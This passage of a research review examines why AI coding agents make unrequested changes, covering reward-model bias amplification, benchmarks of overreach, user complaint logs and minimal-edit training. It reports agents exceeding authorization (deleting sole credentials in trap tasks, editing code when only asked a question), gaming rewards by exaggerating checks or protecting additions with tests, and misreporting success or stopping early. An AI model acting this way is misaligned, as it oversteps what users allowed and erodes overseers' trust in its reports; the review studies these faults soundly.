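If the agent starts out producing A and B equally often and β = 1, it ends up matching the raters' 60/40 split. With a weaker penalty, it produces B far more often than raters chose it. If 60% of raters prefer A instead, training reduces B in the same way, so a reward model that scores additions slightly lower could make them rare.

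These figures hold only if the reward model has learned the raters' gap exactly and applies it to every request of this kind, its score is the only reward, and training continues until it reaches the best policy. Coding agents usually get reward for passing tests too, and an addition that breaks a test could lower the reward by far more than 0.41. Lamparth and colleagues used β = 0.02, which would multiply the odds by more than 600 million at the best policy, but a run of a few hundred steps is very unlikely to get that far. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

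The size of the score gap matters less when training compares each attempt with the others in its group. Common methods subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts add content, four don't, and the reward model scores the added content higher. If nothing else affects the scores, the attempts with added content all get +1 and the others all get −1, whether the gap was 0.04 or 4. In practice, attempts also differ in other ways that affect their scores, which reduces the effect of a small gap. But on easy tasks, where every attempt passes the tests, a slight preference for added content could have a large influence on training.

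A reward model can also influence an agent without reinforcement learning, when its scores are used to select the agent's training examples. If one candidate answer in five is elaborate and elaborate answers always score higher, the highest-scoring of eight candidates will be elaborate 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset this way, keeping the highest-scoring of several answers to each of 30,000 difficult instructions. They used one of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested.

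The chosen answers were long, averaging about 1,300 tokens, but the model trained on them didn't depend on length to win comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the trained model won 30.6% of the time, and 32.8% after an adjustment for length. The same adjustment lowered the win rate of a model trained on Magpie-Pro, a larger dataset, from 28.6% to 24.1%. This is modest evidence that using a reward model to choose training answers doesn't have to teach a model to pad. The difficult instructions probably account for much of the result, since training on 10,000 of them gave an adjusted win rate of 31.0%, against 21.9% for the same number of easy ones.

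### Training runs on web apps

Training runs on code show that what the scorer is shown affects how much an agent writes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training a model to build web pages, using different AI judges to supply the reward. Static judges, which received only source code and fixed screenshots, gave higher scores to longer code, and the model learned to write increasingly verbose CSS and JavaScript (the code that controls a page's appearance and behaviour).

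The team's alternative was an interactive judge. A model plans a series of clicks and keystrokes, software carries them out in a real browser, and a judge scores the recording against a checklist. With this judge, output length stayed stable and the pages scored higher on held-out tasks. The team attributes this to rewarding what the page does instead of its source code. But the interactive judge also received the source code, so access to the code can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the judge gave less weight to long code when it could see whether the page worked.

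*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of evidence more cleanly. It reports the experiment behind Arena's reported gain of 50 leaderboard points from training on an AI agent's use of apps. Votes entered that training indirectly, through reward models that the team fitted to 20,160 votes from Code Arena. The team gave one model only the apps' code and another only recordings of an agent using them. In tests on later votes, the model given recordings from a capable agent predicted 69.0% correctly, nearly matching the 69.7% for the model given the full code.

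The team then trained two copies of a 9-billion-parameter language model to build web apps, one with each reward model. To save money, they used a script that clicked visible controls at random instead of a capable agent that explored each app. Both copies also lost points if an app failed to build or display.

The copy trained on recordings wrote 35.7% less code than the copy trained on code scores, and its apps failed to build 11.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the other. Elsewhere, Chi and colleagues describe the 35.7% as a reduction in the growth of code, which would be a smaller difference. They say the two copies produced work of comparable quality, but their main quality figure compares the recording-trained copy with the model it started from. Among apps that worked, the copy's win rate was 6.7 points higher. An AI judge made those comparisons, and the 50-point gain is an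 estimate based on them, not on new votes.

This is good evidence that the choice of reward model can change how much code an agent writes. It is weaker evidence that human votes are biased toward length, because both reward models were trained on the same votes. The team ran each version once, for 35 updates, without a KL penalty. They cite the Qwen team's work for the claim that reward models based on code favour length, but that work studied prompted AI judges, not models trained on votes.

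The recording-trained copy may also have built the same features with less code, so shorter code doesn't mean fewer additions. A reward model that scores recordings of an app in use could still give credit for every extra button. For the export function, a recording of one normal export would provide no basis for scoring B's validation up or down. B could lose only if the recording included an export that the validation wrongly rejected.

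### Checklists that only add points

Checklists, often called rubrics, can reward additions in a different way. The Qwen team broke each web task into an average of 25.9 items, covering functions, content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. A judge scores each item from 0 to 10. Its instructions are strict about missing or broken features, and the stricter version warns against giving a high score to a well-made feature that doesn't match the requirement. But an unrequested feature only fails to earn points, and the judge doesn't deduct any for including it.

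With that kind of scoring, an agent can raise its expected score by guessing. Suppose 26 items count equally and the agent can't see them. A working feature that satisfies one more item raises the total by about 3.8 points out of 100. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the list includes a confirmation message, adding one raises the score by 0.38 points on average, with no risk of losing points unless it breaks something else. Ten such guesses add almost four points on average. Training can encourage guessing without any such calculation, because attempts with more features will score higher whenever one of the guesses is right.

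The incentive disappears if the checklist contains only what the user clearly asked for and the agent can tell what that is. It is strongest when requests are vague and the checklist's writer fills the gaps with features they would like to see. This argument is based on how the scoring rule works. The Qwen team didn't isolate the effect of additive scoring, and attributes the growth in code to judges that could be influenced by source code.

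Checklists also have advantages. The Qwen team found that they helped human evaluators agree with each other and made them less likely to choose an impressive page that didn't work. The AI judge's ranking of eight models correlated well with the human ranking (0.81 to 0.91). The judge agreed with humans on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, though ties may account for part of the shortfall. Agreement on individual comparisons matters more for training, which compares attempts at the same task rather than the average quality of different models.

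### Removing one bias can strengthen another

An obvious remedy for a bias toward length is to subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this can shift the agent toward something else that the reward model overvalues, which they call reward bias substitution. The magnification formula shows how it could happen. In this invented example, β is 0.1 and the agent starts out equally likely to produce any of three outputs:

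| Output | Original score | Share after training | Score without credit for length | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fix, accurate message | 0 | 1.3% | 0 | 4.5% |
| Padded fix, accurate message | 0.4 | 72.1% | 0 | 4.5% |
| Plain fix, message that exaggerates the checks | 0.3 | 26.5% | 0.3 | 90.9% |

Removing the credit for padding almost eliminates padded fixes, but the agent then exaggerates its checks far more often. A developer who measured only patch length would miss this increase and consider the correction a success.

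Lamparth and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot. They subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward model's score and ran every version four times:

| Average result | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of response, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
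| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused them to change. A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models already tend to give lower scores to answers that express it. Fein and colleagues found that reward models were 22.6% less accurate on average at picking a correct answer when it was worded with uncertainty.

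Some of the lost accuracy may come from forcing answers to be short rather than from substitution. The strongest penalty was severe, at 8 points per 100 tokens. At that rate, the 34 tokens saved would be worth about 2.7 points, enough to outweigh a 90% preference on the Bradley–Terry scale. A milder penalty might have fewer side effects.

The team also tested a published correction that adjusts a trained reward model's scores for length. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. That figure pools answers to different questions, whereas training and selection compare answers to the same question. Among answers to the same question, all four of the recent reward models tended to score longer answers lower after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On maths problems, all five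 models tested tended to score longer answers higher.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of outputs can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every output. The result of training also depends on what the starting model tends to produce, which a fixed set may not show. They construct four starting models that get identical results on the fixed test but have different outcomes after training. To tell the outcomes apart, developers have to measure both the quality of the trained model's outputs and the other features it might have exploited. The team surveyed 30 published works on correcting these biases, and none reported all of that evidence.

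If training penalizes an agent for every changed line to encourage minimal edits, the agent could leave out a test the project requires, skip the leap-day check, or compress its code until it is hard to read. Counting changed lines would not detect these problems.

### Out-of-scope actions in training

None of these training runs measured how often an agent went beyond what a user had authorized. Chi and colleagues measured only the length of code in new apps. Lamparth and colleagues trained a chatbot, and Wen and colleagues' earlier run involved short answers and self-contained programs. The Qwen team trained a coding model on real users' reactions, including complaints about unrequested changes, and gained 13.3 points on one private benchmark, but that gain doesn't show whether the model made fewer such changes.

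A direct experiment would start with pairs of finished agent work in which one output contains a working but unrequested change. Researchers would train one reward model on raters' actual choices and another on the same pairs, relabeled so that the output that stayed within the request wins whenever both are correct. They could then train copies of one agent against each reward model, using the same tasks and test rewards, and repeat the runs several times.

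On new tasks, the researchers could count unneeded code as Goel and colleagues did, by undoing each block and rerunning the tests. Agents can change more than code, so the researchers would also need tasks like Qu and colleagues' untidy folder, where an overeager agent might delete the only copy of the production passwords. If the agent trained on raters' choices overstepped more often, the preference judgments would be a cause. If both agents overstepped equally often, the cause would more likely be something they shared, such as the starting model or training on long tasks, which Moonshot suspects is the cause in Kimi K3. The researchers would also have to check for missing tests and exaggerated messages, in case the more restrained agent had found another way to earn a high score.

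## How often agents exceed requests in use, and how users respond

Agents overstep in 0.2% to 57% of benchmark runs, depending on the agent and the test. The range is narrower in records of ordinary coding sessions, at roughly 4% to 12%.

### Scenarios that invite overreach

The OverEager benchmark, released in May 2026, has 500 tasks, such as tidying a folder that holds the only copy of the production passwords. Each task contains at least one trap, an action the user hasn't authorized but an agent might take while doing the job. Qu and colleagues ran four agent products about 7,500 times in total and used software to check the files and logs for triggered traps. In a sample of 50 runs that a person also checked, the software caught every case of overreach, but about a quarter of its flags were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

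In a pilot with 76 scenarios, agents overstepped far less when the prompt stated what the user had authorized. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt included that statement. On Claude Code running GLM-4.6, which is not an Anthropic model, removing the statement raised the rate of overstepping from 0% to 17.1%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%.

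The effect is probably smaller across a wider range of tasks. When the team also varied the scenarios' wording, files and other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. The pilot results were also unstable, with a third model, MiniMax-M2.7, showing rates of 21.1% and 6.6% on two random seeds without the statement.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searched for the scenarios most likely to make each agent overstep. It tested four products with five models each and found overeager behaviour in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. The rate was lowest for GPT-5.3-Codex in Gemini CLI (4.8%) and highest for GLM-5 in OpenHands (57.2%).

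The SNARE team warns that these are elicitation rates, which measure how often a test can provoke the behaviour. Every scenario deliberately gave the agent an opportunity to overstep, and the team kept only those in which a scripted cautious agent and a scripted overeager one would act differently. The team then added one or two nudges to the prompt or files, and ran extra tests on the kinds of scenario in which that agent had already overstepped. If one everyday task in 20 offered a similar opportunity, and an agent took it 19.5% of the time, the agent would overstep in about 1% of everyday tasks. Nobody has measured how common such opportunities are, so the benchmark's figure can't be converted into an everyday rate.

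The scenarios probably raised the rate more than steering the runs did. The team reserved 360 of each agent's 500 runs to cover all 24 types of overreach, and the rate didn't rise as sampling continued.

SNARE also used a broader scoring rule, which counted any unexpected file that an agent added or deleted, even one the user would have accepted. That may be part of the reason the two benchmarks disagree about which products overstep most:

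| Product | OverEager, range across three models | OverEager, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SNARE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.8–27.7% | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.0–13.1% | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4–13.5% | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 0.2–4.5% | 1.1% | 42.8% |

With the same model, OpenHands did best on one benchmark and worst on the other. This may be because it leaves temporary files behind, which would lower its score under the broader rule, but the team didn't test that explanation. Results on both benchmarks suggest that the product matters more than the model. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which also found that agents "change more than asked", attributes the differences between products mainly to the tools they give the model.

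### Tasks with nothing left to fix

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leave a program alone when the reported bug has already been fixed. Its benchmark, FixedBench, consists of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the correct fix applied in advance. Agents received the old bug report and could add tests or documentation without penalty, but any change to the program counted as a failure. The five models made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

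These edits were unneeded, but they weren't clearly unauthorized, since the user had asked for a fix. The wording of the request had a large effect on how often agents made them:

| Instruction | Needless edits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Needless edits, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
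| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Asking the agent for a reproduction first didn't help unless it was also told it could leave the code alone. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made no significant difference.

Gloaguen and colleagues blame an "action bias", which they think comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. The logs give this some support, because some agents edited the code even after recognizing that the bug was gone. If the explanation is right, agents could learn to make needless changes even if no rater prefers them.

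But a general urge to act can't easily explain the results of a second experiment. The team took 150 tasks and applied a faulty fix written by a weaker model, so that real work remained. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. Both models did so somewhat more often than when the bug was really gone. The two sets of tasks weren't identical, so this small difference may mean little, but the agents were clearly poor at telling finished work from unfinished. The prompt that allowed them to change nothing made this worse. With that prompt, GPT-5.4 mini left 93.6% of the broken programs unchanged.

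### Objections in real sessions

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, gives the closest thing to an everyday rate of overreach. The team had a language model classify about 42,900 sessions from five weeks of developers' ordinary work. It flagged unrequested changes in 6.6% of sessions and failures to follow instructions in 16%. The 6.6% may be an undercount, because excessive editing was counted as a failure to follow instructions. It may also include false flags, since the team aimed for only 80% of flags to be correct. The team had drawn up the categories by reading sessions that users marked with "Dislike", so some developers evidently minded unrequested changes, but the 6.6% includes changes that nobody complained about.

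Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, studied how users react, using logs that open-source developers agreed to publish. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts. In the Claude Code sessions, 45.7% of prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%.

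Users often interrupted just as the agent finished its plan and was about to start work. That step accounted for 0.1% of the agents' tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. Some users evidently prefer to redirect an agent before it has changed anything.

Users committed 59.4% of the code that agents wrote, up from 44.3% in the April version of the dataset. They deleted about 30% before committing. Some of the deleted code may have been unrequested, but some was presumably wrong or written to try out an idea.

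Baumann and colleagues didn't record what share of the pushback concerned unrequested work. Their "correction" category includes users who changed their minds, so 45.7% is not an error rate. The labels are also rough, since the model that assigned them agreed with human experts on whether a prompt was pushback 79% of the time in a test set of 100 prompts.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, did classify complaints by subject. They combined early SWE-chat logs with a larger public collection, 20,574 sessions in all, and used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected. In 10.2% of these episodes, the agent had gone beyond the request. Some agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it, while others added infrastructure to a narrow task. There were about eight such episodes per 100 sessions, which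 is close to Meta's figure, although Meta counted changes rather than objections.

The true share of complaints about unrequested work is probably higher than 10.2%, because some cases in the largest category, breaking a rule the developer had stated (38.3%), were also overreach. In one case, a developer asked for minimal code and the agent added edge-case checks for data that was already validated. Those checks are very similar to the validation in Output B, the larger fix to the export function.

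In 39% of these overreach episodes, the agent had also misread what the developer wanted, so not all overreach comes from a habit of adding more. Overreach became less common between February 2025 and April 2026, as the rate of objections and the share about overreach fell. Among episodes with a logged ending, developers took over the work more often after overreach (13.3%) than after any other fault. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining to the agent what to remove.

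### Ratings on the OpenHands platform

Complaints don't show how satisfied users were overall. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) asked users for a rating from one to five stars each time the OpenHands agent finished a stretch of work. Their field study covered more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 people. The average rating was 4.07, but users rated only about 5% of sessions.

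Rated sessions contained more user messages than unrated ones, so the users who gave ratings may have been more engaged. The users' tone and the agent's faults were similar in both groups. Most users who gave ratings did so in only one session.

The best predictors of user satisfaction were the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed code to the project's repository, but even these were weak. The team's best model used 15 features, and its predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with the actual ratings, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation. LLM judges that read the whole session predicted the ratings less accurately and rated sessions more harshly than the users did.

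One of the 15 features was scope creep, meaning features the user had neither requested nor approved. A language model searched the users' messages for evidence of it and found it in 4% to 12% of rated sessions, depending on the version of the agent. Users significantly preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, although its sessions had slightly more scope creep (about 12%, against 9% for each of the others). These differences in scope creep could be due to chance. In another comparison, users preferred the version that displayed its plan, which had slightly less scope creep than the version without a plan. So it's unclear from the ratings whether users punished or rewarded additions.

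### Voters and people who keep the code

A developer who has to maintain a change might object to something that an arena voter would reward. The evidence so far is suggestive, but the two groups were judging different kinds of work. Arena users who compared data analyses most often said the winner was "more complete", while developers working on their own projects complain about unrequested changes and sometimes undo them.

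Session logs also record objections much better than approval. Tang and colleagues deliberately left out unrequested actions that drew no complaint, so their data can't show whether most users dislike additions. Suppose users object to additions in eight sessions out of 100. If agents added something in 10 of the 100 sessions, most users who received additions disliked them. If agents added something in 40, most either accepted the additions or didn't notice them.

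The OpenHands ratings can't settle the question either. Those users were working on their own tasks, but they rated the agent as soon as it stopped, before they had to maintain any of its code.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) provides a little more evidence, using simulated users. It replayed 89 recorded sessions with two agents, one told to avoid the actions the real user had objected to and the other told to repeat them. The first agent won 66.3% of comparisons, on a score that combined completed goals with how few messages the user had to send. But the real users had objected to all kinds of faults, not just agents doing too much, and the simulated users were modelled on the same sessions. In a separate study, 14 of 16 developers changed how they ranked three agents after reading replays of their own sessions with those agents. Seeing agents tackle their own work can evidently change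 people's judgments, but this doesn't show that the developers came to prefer agents that do less.

SWE-chat could be used to test directly whether developers and outside voters judge unrequested changes differently, because it traces each committed line to a person or an agent. Researchers could label the agents' changes as requested or unrequested, then check which ones developers kept, both at the first commit and some months later. They could also show the same changes to outside voters. If the voters favoured additions that the developers had deleted, that would be good evidence of a difference.

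### Stopping too early

Agents also do too little. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that guessed which tests an evaluator would run, wrote a couple of easy ones, and stopped as soon as those passed. They left edge cases unchecked and didn't meet the real requirement. Fu notes that Anthropic calls this kind of behaviour "agentic laziness", and says it tends to get worse as models become more capable. Fu writes as a practitioner and doesn't report measured rates.

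Users appear to complain more about unfinished work than about extra work. On OpenHands, the same language model found evidence of unfinished or non-working code in 35% to 54% of rated sessions, roughly four to nine times as often as scope creep. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, 22.6% of objections involved an agent misreporting its work, typically by claiming success too early, and that share was growing. Neither figure measures precisely how often agents stop early, since an agent can work for a long time and still deliver broken code.

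Other agents run for too long. *Termination Lag* (2026) describes coding agents that reach a correct patch early but stop late. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents repair tasks with added obstacles that they couldn't overcome without outside help. In nearly every run that needed help, the agent collected enough evidence to show that it was stuck, yet a third of these runs used up their whole budget. A long run doesn't necessarily produce more added content, though, because the agent may spend the extra steps checking its work or retrying something that can't succeed.

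Fu's explanation is that agents learn to satisfy the grader they imagine, which could lead them both to add unrequested work and to neglect harder tests and edge cases. If training simply taught them that more is better, they should do more of that testing too. If raters see only the patch, an agent could gain from Output B's README edit and lose nothing by skipping the time-zone check.

The two faults could also have separate causes, such as long tasks that reward persistence and shallow tests that reward stopping early. Researchers could investigate this by training copies of one agent on the same tasks while varying what the grader sees. If the copy whose grader could see the full trajectory and a set of hidden edge cases added less and checked more than the others, that would support Fu's explanation.

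## Judging methods that penalize unrequested work

If agents learn to satisfy their graders, a grader that marks down unrequested work might teach them to stop doing it. The grader has to recognize such work first, either from the patch alone or by comparing the patch with the request.

### Measuring excess in a patch

Unrequested work is easiest to measure when researchers already know the smallest correct fix. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took 400 short, working Python functions and planted one or two small bugs in each, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". The smallest fix is to undo the planted bugs, which in half of the tasks means editing a single token, such as a name, number or symbol.

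They compare three versions of each function: the corrupted one (C), the minimal repair (G, for "gold") and the model's repair (M). The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of tokens that must change to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version.

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose the faulty export function has 100 tokens and the correct fix replaces one of them. Output A, the one-line fix, makes only that change, so its excess is 0. Output B also inserts 40 tokens of validation, which makes its function 140 tokens long. Its excess is 41/140 − 1/100, or about 0.28. The measure covers only the function's code, so B's test file and README edit don't count.

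When Zhu and colleagues asked only for a fix, the average excess across 50 model configurations was 0.195. In one case, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines, including input validation, when changing one line would have been enough. Of the 530 most excessive repairs, a language model classified 64% as adding broad validation, checks or fallbacks, and 24% as adding features such as plots. B's validation is therefore typical of over-editing.

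Three developers then compared 100 pairs of passing repairs. The measure agreed with the majority on which repair was easier to review in 94.8% of decided cases, and on which was more faithful to the original code in 96.9%. These figures show that people can recognize excess fairly consistently when asked a specific question about it. The developers didn't say which repair they would rather receive, so the result doesn't establish that they dislike additions.

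Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, use a simpler measure that doesn't require knowing the minimal repair. They count how many characters a patch changes, ignoring comments and spacing, and average this over the bugs a model fixes. Three annotators chose the more reasonable of two passing patches for each of 50 Java bugs. In a second round, limited to cases where the measures conflicted, the character count's agreement with individual annotators was 0.68 to 0.84, where 0 is chance. A count of changed lines scored between −0.14 and 0.13, perhaps because it treats a one-character correction the same as a rewritten line. The annotators had instructions to avoid unnecessary changes, so this also tested whether people recognize excess, not whether they mind it.

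### Removing parts of a patch

The removal method of Goel and colleagues undoes each block of changes and reruns the tests. It can be used on real projects where nobody knows the minimal repair. In their example, which is similar to the export function, a date-reading function should return nothing when given an empty string, but it raises an error. The agent's patch has four blocks: a type check, a debugging message, the fix and a renamed variable. The test fails only when the fix is undone, so only one of the four blocks is needed.

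Half of the code blocks in Output B are needed, because undoing the corrected line makes the date test fail but undoing the validation doesn't. This result depends on where the agent put the validation, because the method merges changes separated by at most one unchanged line. Validation written directly above the corrected line would count as part of a needed block.

Undoing blocks one at a time can also make needed code look unneeded. If two new checks each prevent the same error, the tests still pass when either one is removed, although removing both would bring the error back. Still, the method's verdicts predicted fairly well whether a block lay outside every function the developer had changed, while block size predicted this no better than chance. Human reviewers have not yet checked the verdicts.

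### Judges that read the request

Neither kind of measure takes what the user said into account. An LLM judge can, and Lim and Neo built one for their continuation audits. They cut a real coding session partway through and had a language model continue it, playing the user and inventing the results of the agent's commands. The judge reads the whole session but scores only what the agent does after the cut.

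The judge's prompt starts with what the user authorized, including any limits, permissions and earlier approvals. A vague request such as "fix the build" gives the agent more latitude than a precise one. The judge then labels each action as requested, necessary for the request, an expansion of scope or a destructive shortcut. There are further labels for unauthorized writes and silent assumptions. For anything beyond the core request, the judge checks whether the task required the action, whether it would surprise a reasonable user, and whether it broke a stated limit.

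The judge gives two scores from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Deviation measures how far the agent went beyond its authorization and how openly it did so. Consequence measures how hard the unauthorized actions are to reverse and what systems they affect. Telling the user about a change can lower the deviation score but not the consequence score. The judge gives no credit for good work on either scale, so a well-tested unrequested feature scores the same as a botched one.

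Under these rules, Output B would probably score 4 or 5 for deviation if the agent disclosed the validation and 6 if it didn't. The consequence score would be about 2, because the user can easily undo the change. If the agent had only offered to write the validation, both scores would be 1. The judge would not mark Output B down further for rejecting dates that the export used to accept, because the judge is instructed to leave bugs to other graders.

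There is little evidence that the judge's verdicts are right. In the published check, one annotator reviewed 30 audits, ten for each of three narrower judges that each look for a single behaviour. The check didn't cover the broad judge that gives the two scores.

One of the narrower judges checks whether agents treat questions as instructions. The simulated user asks why some code is slow or how feasible a feature would be, but never requests a change. The agents' general instructions also included "make the smallest change that correctly accomplishes the user's request". Even so, when the user asked DeepSeek V4 Pro how feasible a feature would be, the model replied that it had already implemented it. The judge found unrequested file changes in 31 of 100 sessions for Kimi K3, 15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

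The annotator agreed with this judge in seven of ten cases. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the annotator didn't count as changes. The judge's rules count them, so Lim and Neo kept its verdicts. If such edits don't count, an estimated 55% of its positive verdicts would remain. At that rate, Kimi K3's count would fall from 31 sessions to about 17, but this is very rough because it is based on ten cases. People would probably disagree about B's README edit for the same reason. In the other scenarios, where something blocks the agent's work, the annotator and the judges agreed on all 18 cases the annotator was able to decide.

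### Whether instructions and reviews reduce excess

Asking for a smaller change often works. When Zhu and colleagues added a clause asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. When Yang and colleagues gave a similar instruction to an older, 6.7-billion-parameter model, it fixed more bugs, but its average edit grew from 143 characters to 149. Those averages cover only the bugs the model fixed, so the increase may come from additional bugs that needed larger changes.

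Another option is to have the model review its work before submitting it. Goel and colleagues showed models their own finished patches, or in a few cases those of a closely related model, and told them to delete any code block they couldn't justify. By the stricter of the team's two checks, 65.7% of the deleted blocks were unneeded, but the models found only 35.5% of all the unneeded blocks. The deletions broke 1.8% of the patches the team retested.

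A model can therefore recognize some of its own excess. The team designed a version in which agents reviewed their changes before submitting them, but didn't run it, so the team didn't test whether an agent would write less if it knew a review was coming.

Cleaning up after debugging would remove very little of the unneeded code. Only 4% of it came from steps where the agent was exploring or testing an idea, while 83% came from steps where the agent wrote its proposed fix. Stopping as soon as the agent's own tests passed also made almost no difference, because most of the unneeded code had already been written. The models have apparently learned to include the extra code as part of a fix, which is a reason to try changing their training.

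### Training for minimal edits

Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,141 programs with planted bugs. During reinforcement learning, a failed repair received a reward of −0.2, and a passing repair received 0.1 minus its excess. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. Each pair contained two passing repairs, with the smaller one marked as preferred.

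The team then tested the models on 20 kinds of bug that weren't in the training data:

| Training method | Pass rate | Average excess of passing repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating minimal repairs | 0.458 | −0.008 |
| Imitating the model's own smallest passing repairs | 0.780 | 0.107 |
| DPO, smaller repair preferred | 0.787 | 0.092 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for passing only | 0.735 | 0.189 |
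| Reinforcement learning, with the penalty for excess | 0.782 | 0.050 |

The last two rows give the clearest comparison. Adding the penalty cut the excess by almost three quarters without lowering the pass rate. The trained model also kept its score on a general coding test, while the models trained by imitation or DPO lost 5 to 15 points. On real Java bugs, it made smaller edits with almost the same pass rate (7.0%, compared with 7.4% before training).

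The DPO result is more directly relevant to preference judgments. The model trained to always prefer the smaller of two correct repairs did about half as much excess editing as the model rewarded only for passing, although the two models also differed in training method. If raters consistently preferred larger repairs, the same method would presumably train a model to make larger edits, but real raters would be much less consistent than a rule that compares their sizes.

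Yang and colleagues obtained a similar result by training a model to imitate correct programs. They gave double weight to the parts of each correct program that were already in the faulty one, so the model learned to copy them. The extra weight raised the share of bugs fixed at the first attempt from 8.3% to 10.1% and shortened the average edit from 111 characters to 81. With quadruple weight, the model fixed only 8.2% of the bugs and its average edit grew to 107 characters.

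These experiments involved repairs to single functions or files. They don't show whether the training would stop an agent from adding files to a project, changing its settings or deleting an old backup.

### Costs of penalizing additions

A size penalty can make a correct patch score lower than a broken one. Under Zhu and colleagues' reward, Output B would earn 0.1 − 0.28 = −0.18, barely more than the −0.2 for leaving the date wrong, and with four more tokens of validation it would earn less than that failure. Some heavily penalized repairs are good ones. An annotator reviewed 100 passing repairs with high excess and judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and 4 to be unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 17.7% had been wrongly singled out.

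*CROCODIL* (2026) adjusts the penalty to the size of the task. Its reward for a small edit is

R = 1 / (1 + α · Dm/Dh)

where D is the number of characters changed (plus one) times the number of lines changed (plus one), for the model (m) and the human developer (h). If α is 1, an edit that matches the developer's in size scores 0.5, and one with four times the developer's D scores 0.2. This applies equally to a one-line fix and a large feature, so the agent can make big changes when the task needs them. But an agent that changes nothing gets the highest score of all, so this reward is useful only alongside another one for correct work.

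Lim and Neo's judge has the same gap. Its instructions put excessive questions and refusals out of scope, so an agent that does nothing gets the best possible scores. This is a practical risk, as GPT-5.4 mini showed with the unfinished repairs in FixedBench.

Removal tests can also penalize useful code that the tests don't cover. Goel and colleagues probed blocks of the agents' code that looked unneeded, and 35.5% of the probed blocks changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's fix. They also deleted every block that could be removed without causing the agent's own tests or the project's existing tests to fail. This removed 67.3% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the deleted blocks were needed, and 10.9% of the patches no longer solved the task. An agent trained with such a penalty could learn not to handle untested edge cases.

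It could also learn to protect its additions. Output B includes tests, and if one of them covers the new validation, deleting the validation makes that test fail, so the unrequested code looks necessary. In a simulation of this kind of pruning, the agents' own tests protected 22.7% of the unneeded blocks.

Judges that read the request avoid some of these mistakes, but they have to guess what the user meant. In one audit, the user asked whether there was a better way to handle some builds. Kimi K3 reasoned, "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution", and eventually edited a file. Some users would have been glad of the edit, but the judge can't find out whether this one would, because the user is simulated. If developers used the judge's verdicts as rewards, the agent would learn the judge's assumptions about users, which may be wrong for any particular user.

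### Subtracting, scoring separately or asking

Subtracting points for additions is the easiest way to use these measures in training, and it can distinguish between attempts that all pass the tests. But developers have to decide how much extra code outweighs a correct fix, and the penalty can lead to bias substitution, where one bias replaces another. It works best for small bug fixes, where a much larger patch is usually a bad sign.

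Developers don't have to set that exchange rate if they score scope separately. They can rank attempts by correctness first and use scope only to choose among the correct ones. Output A then beats Output B, but B still beats any patch that leaves the date wrong. They would also need a separate score for omissions, because otherwise a patch that skipped a required test could rank first because it was smaller.

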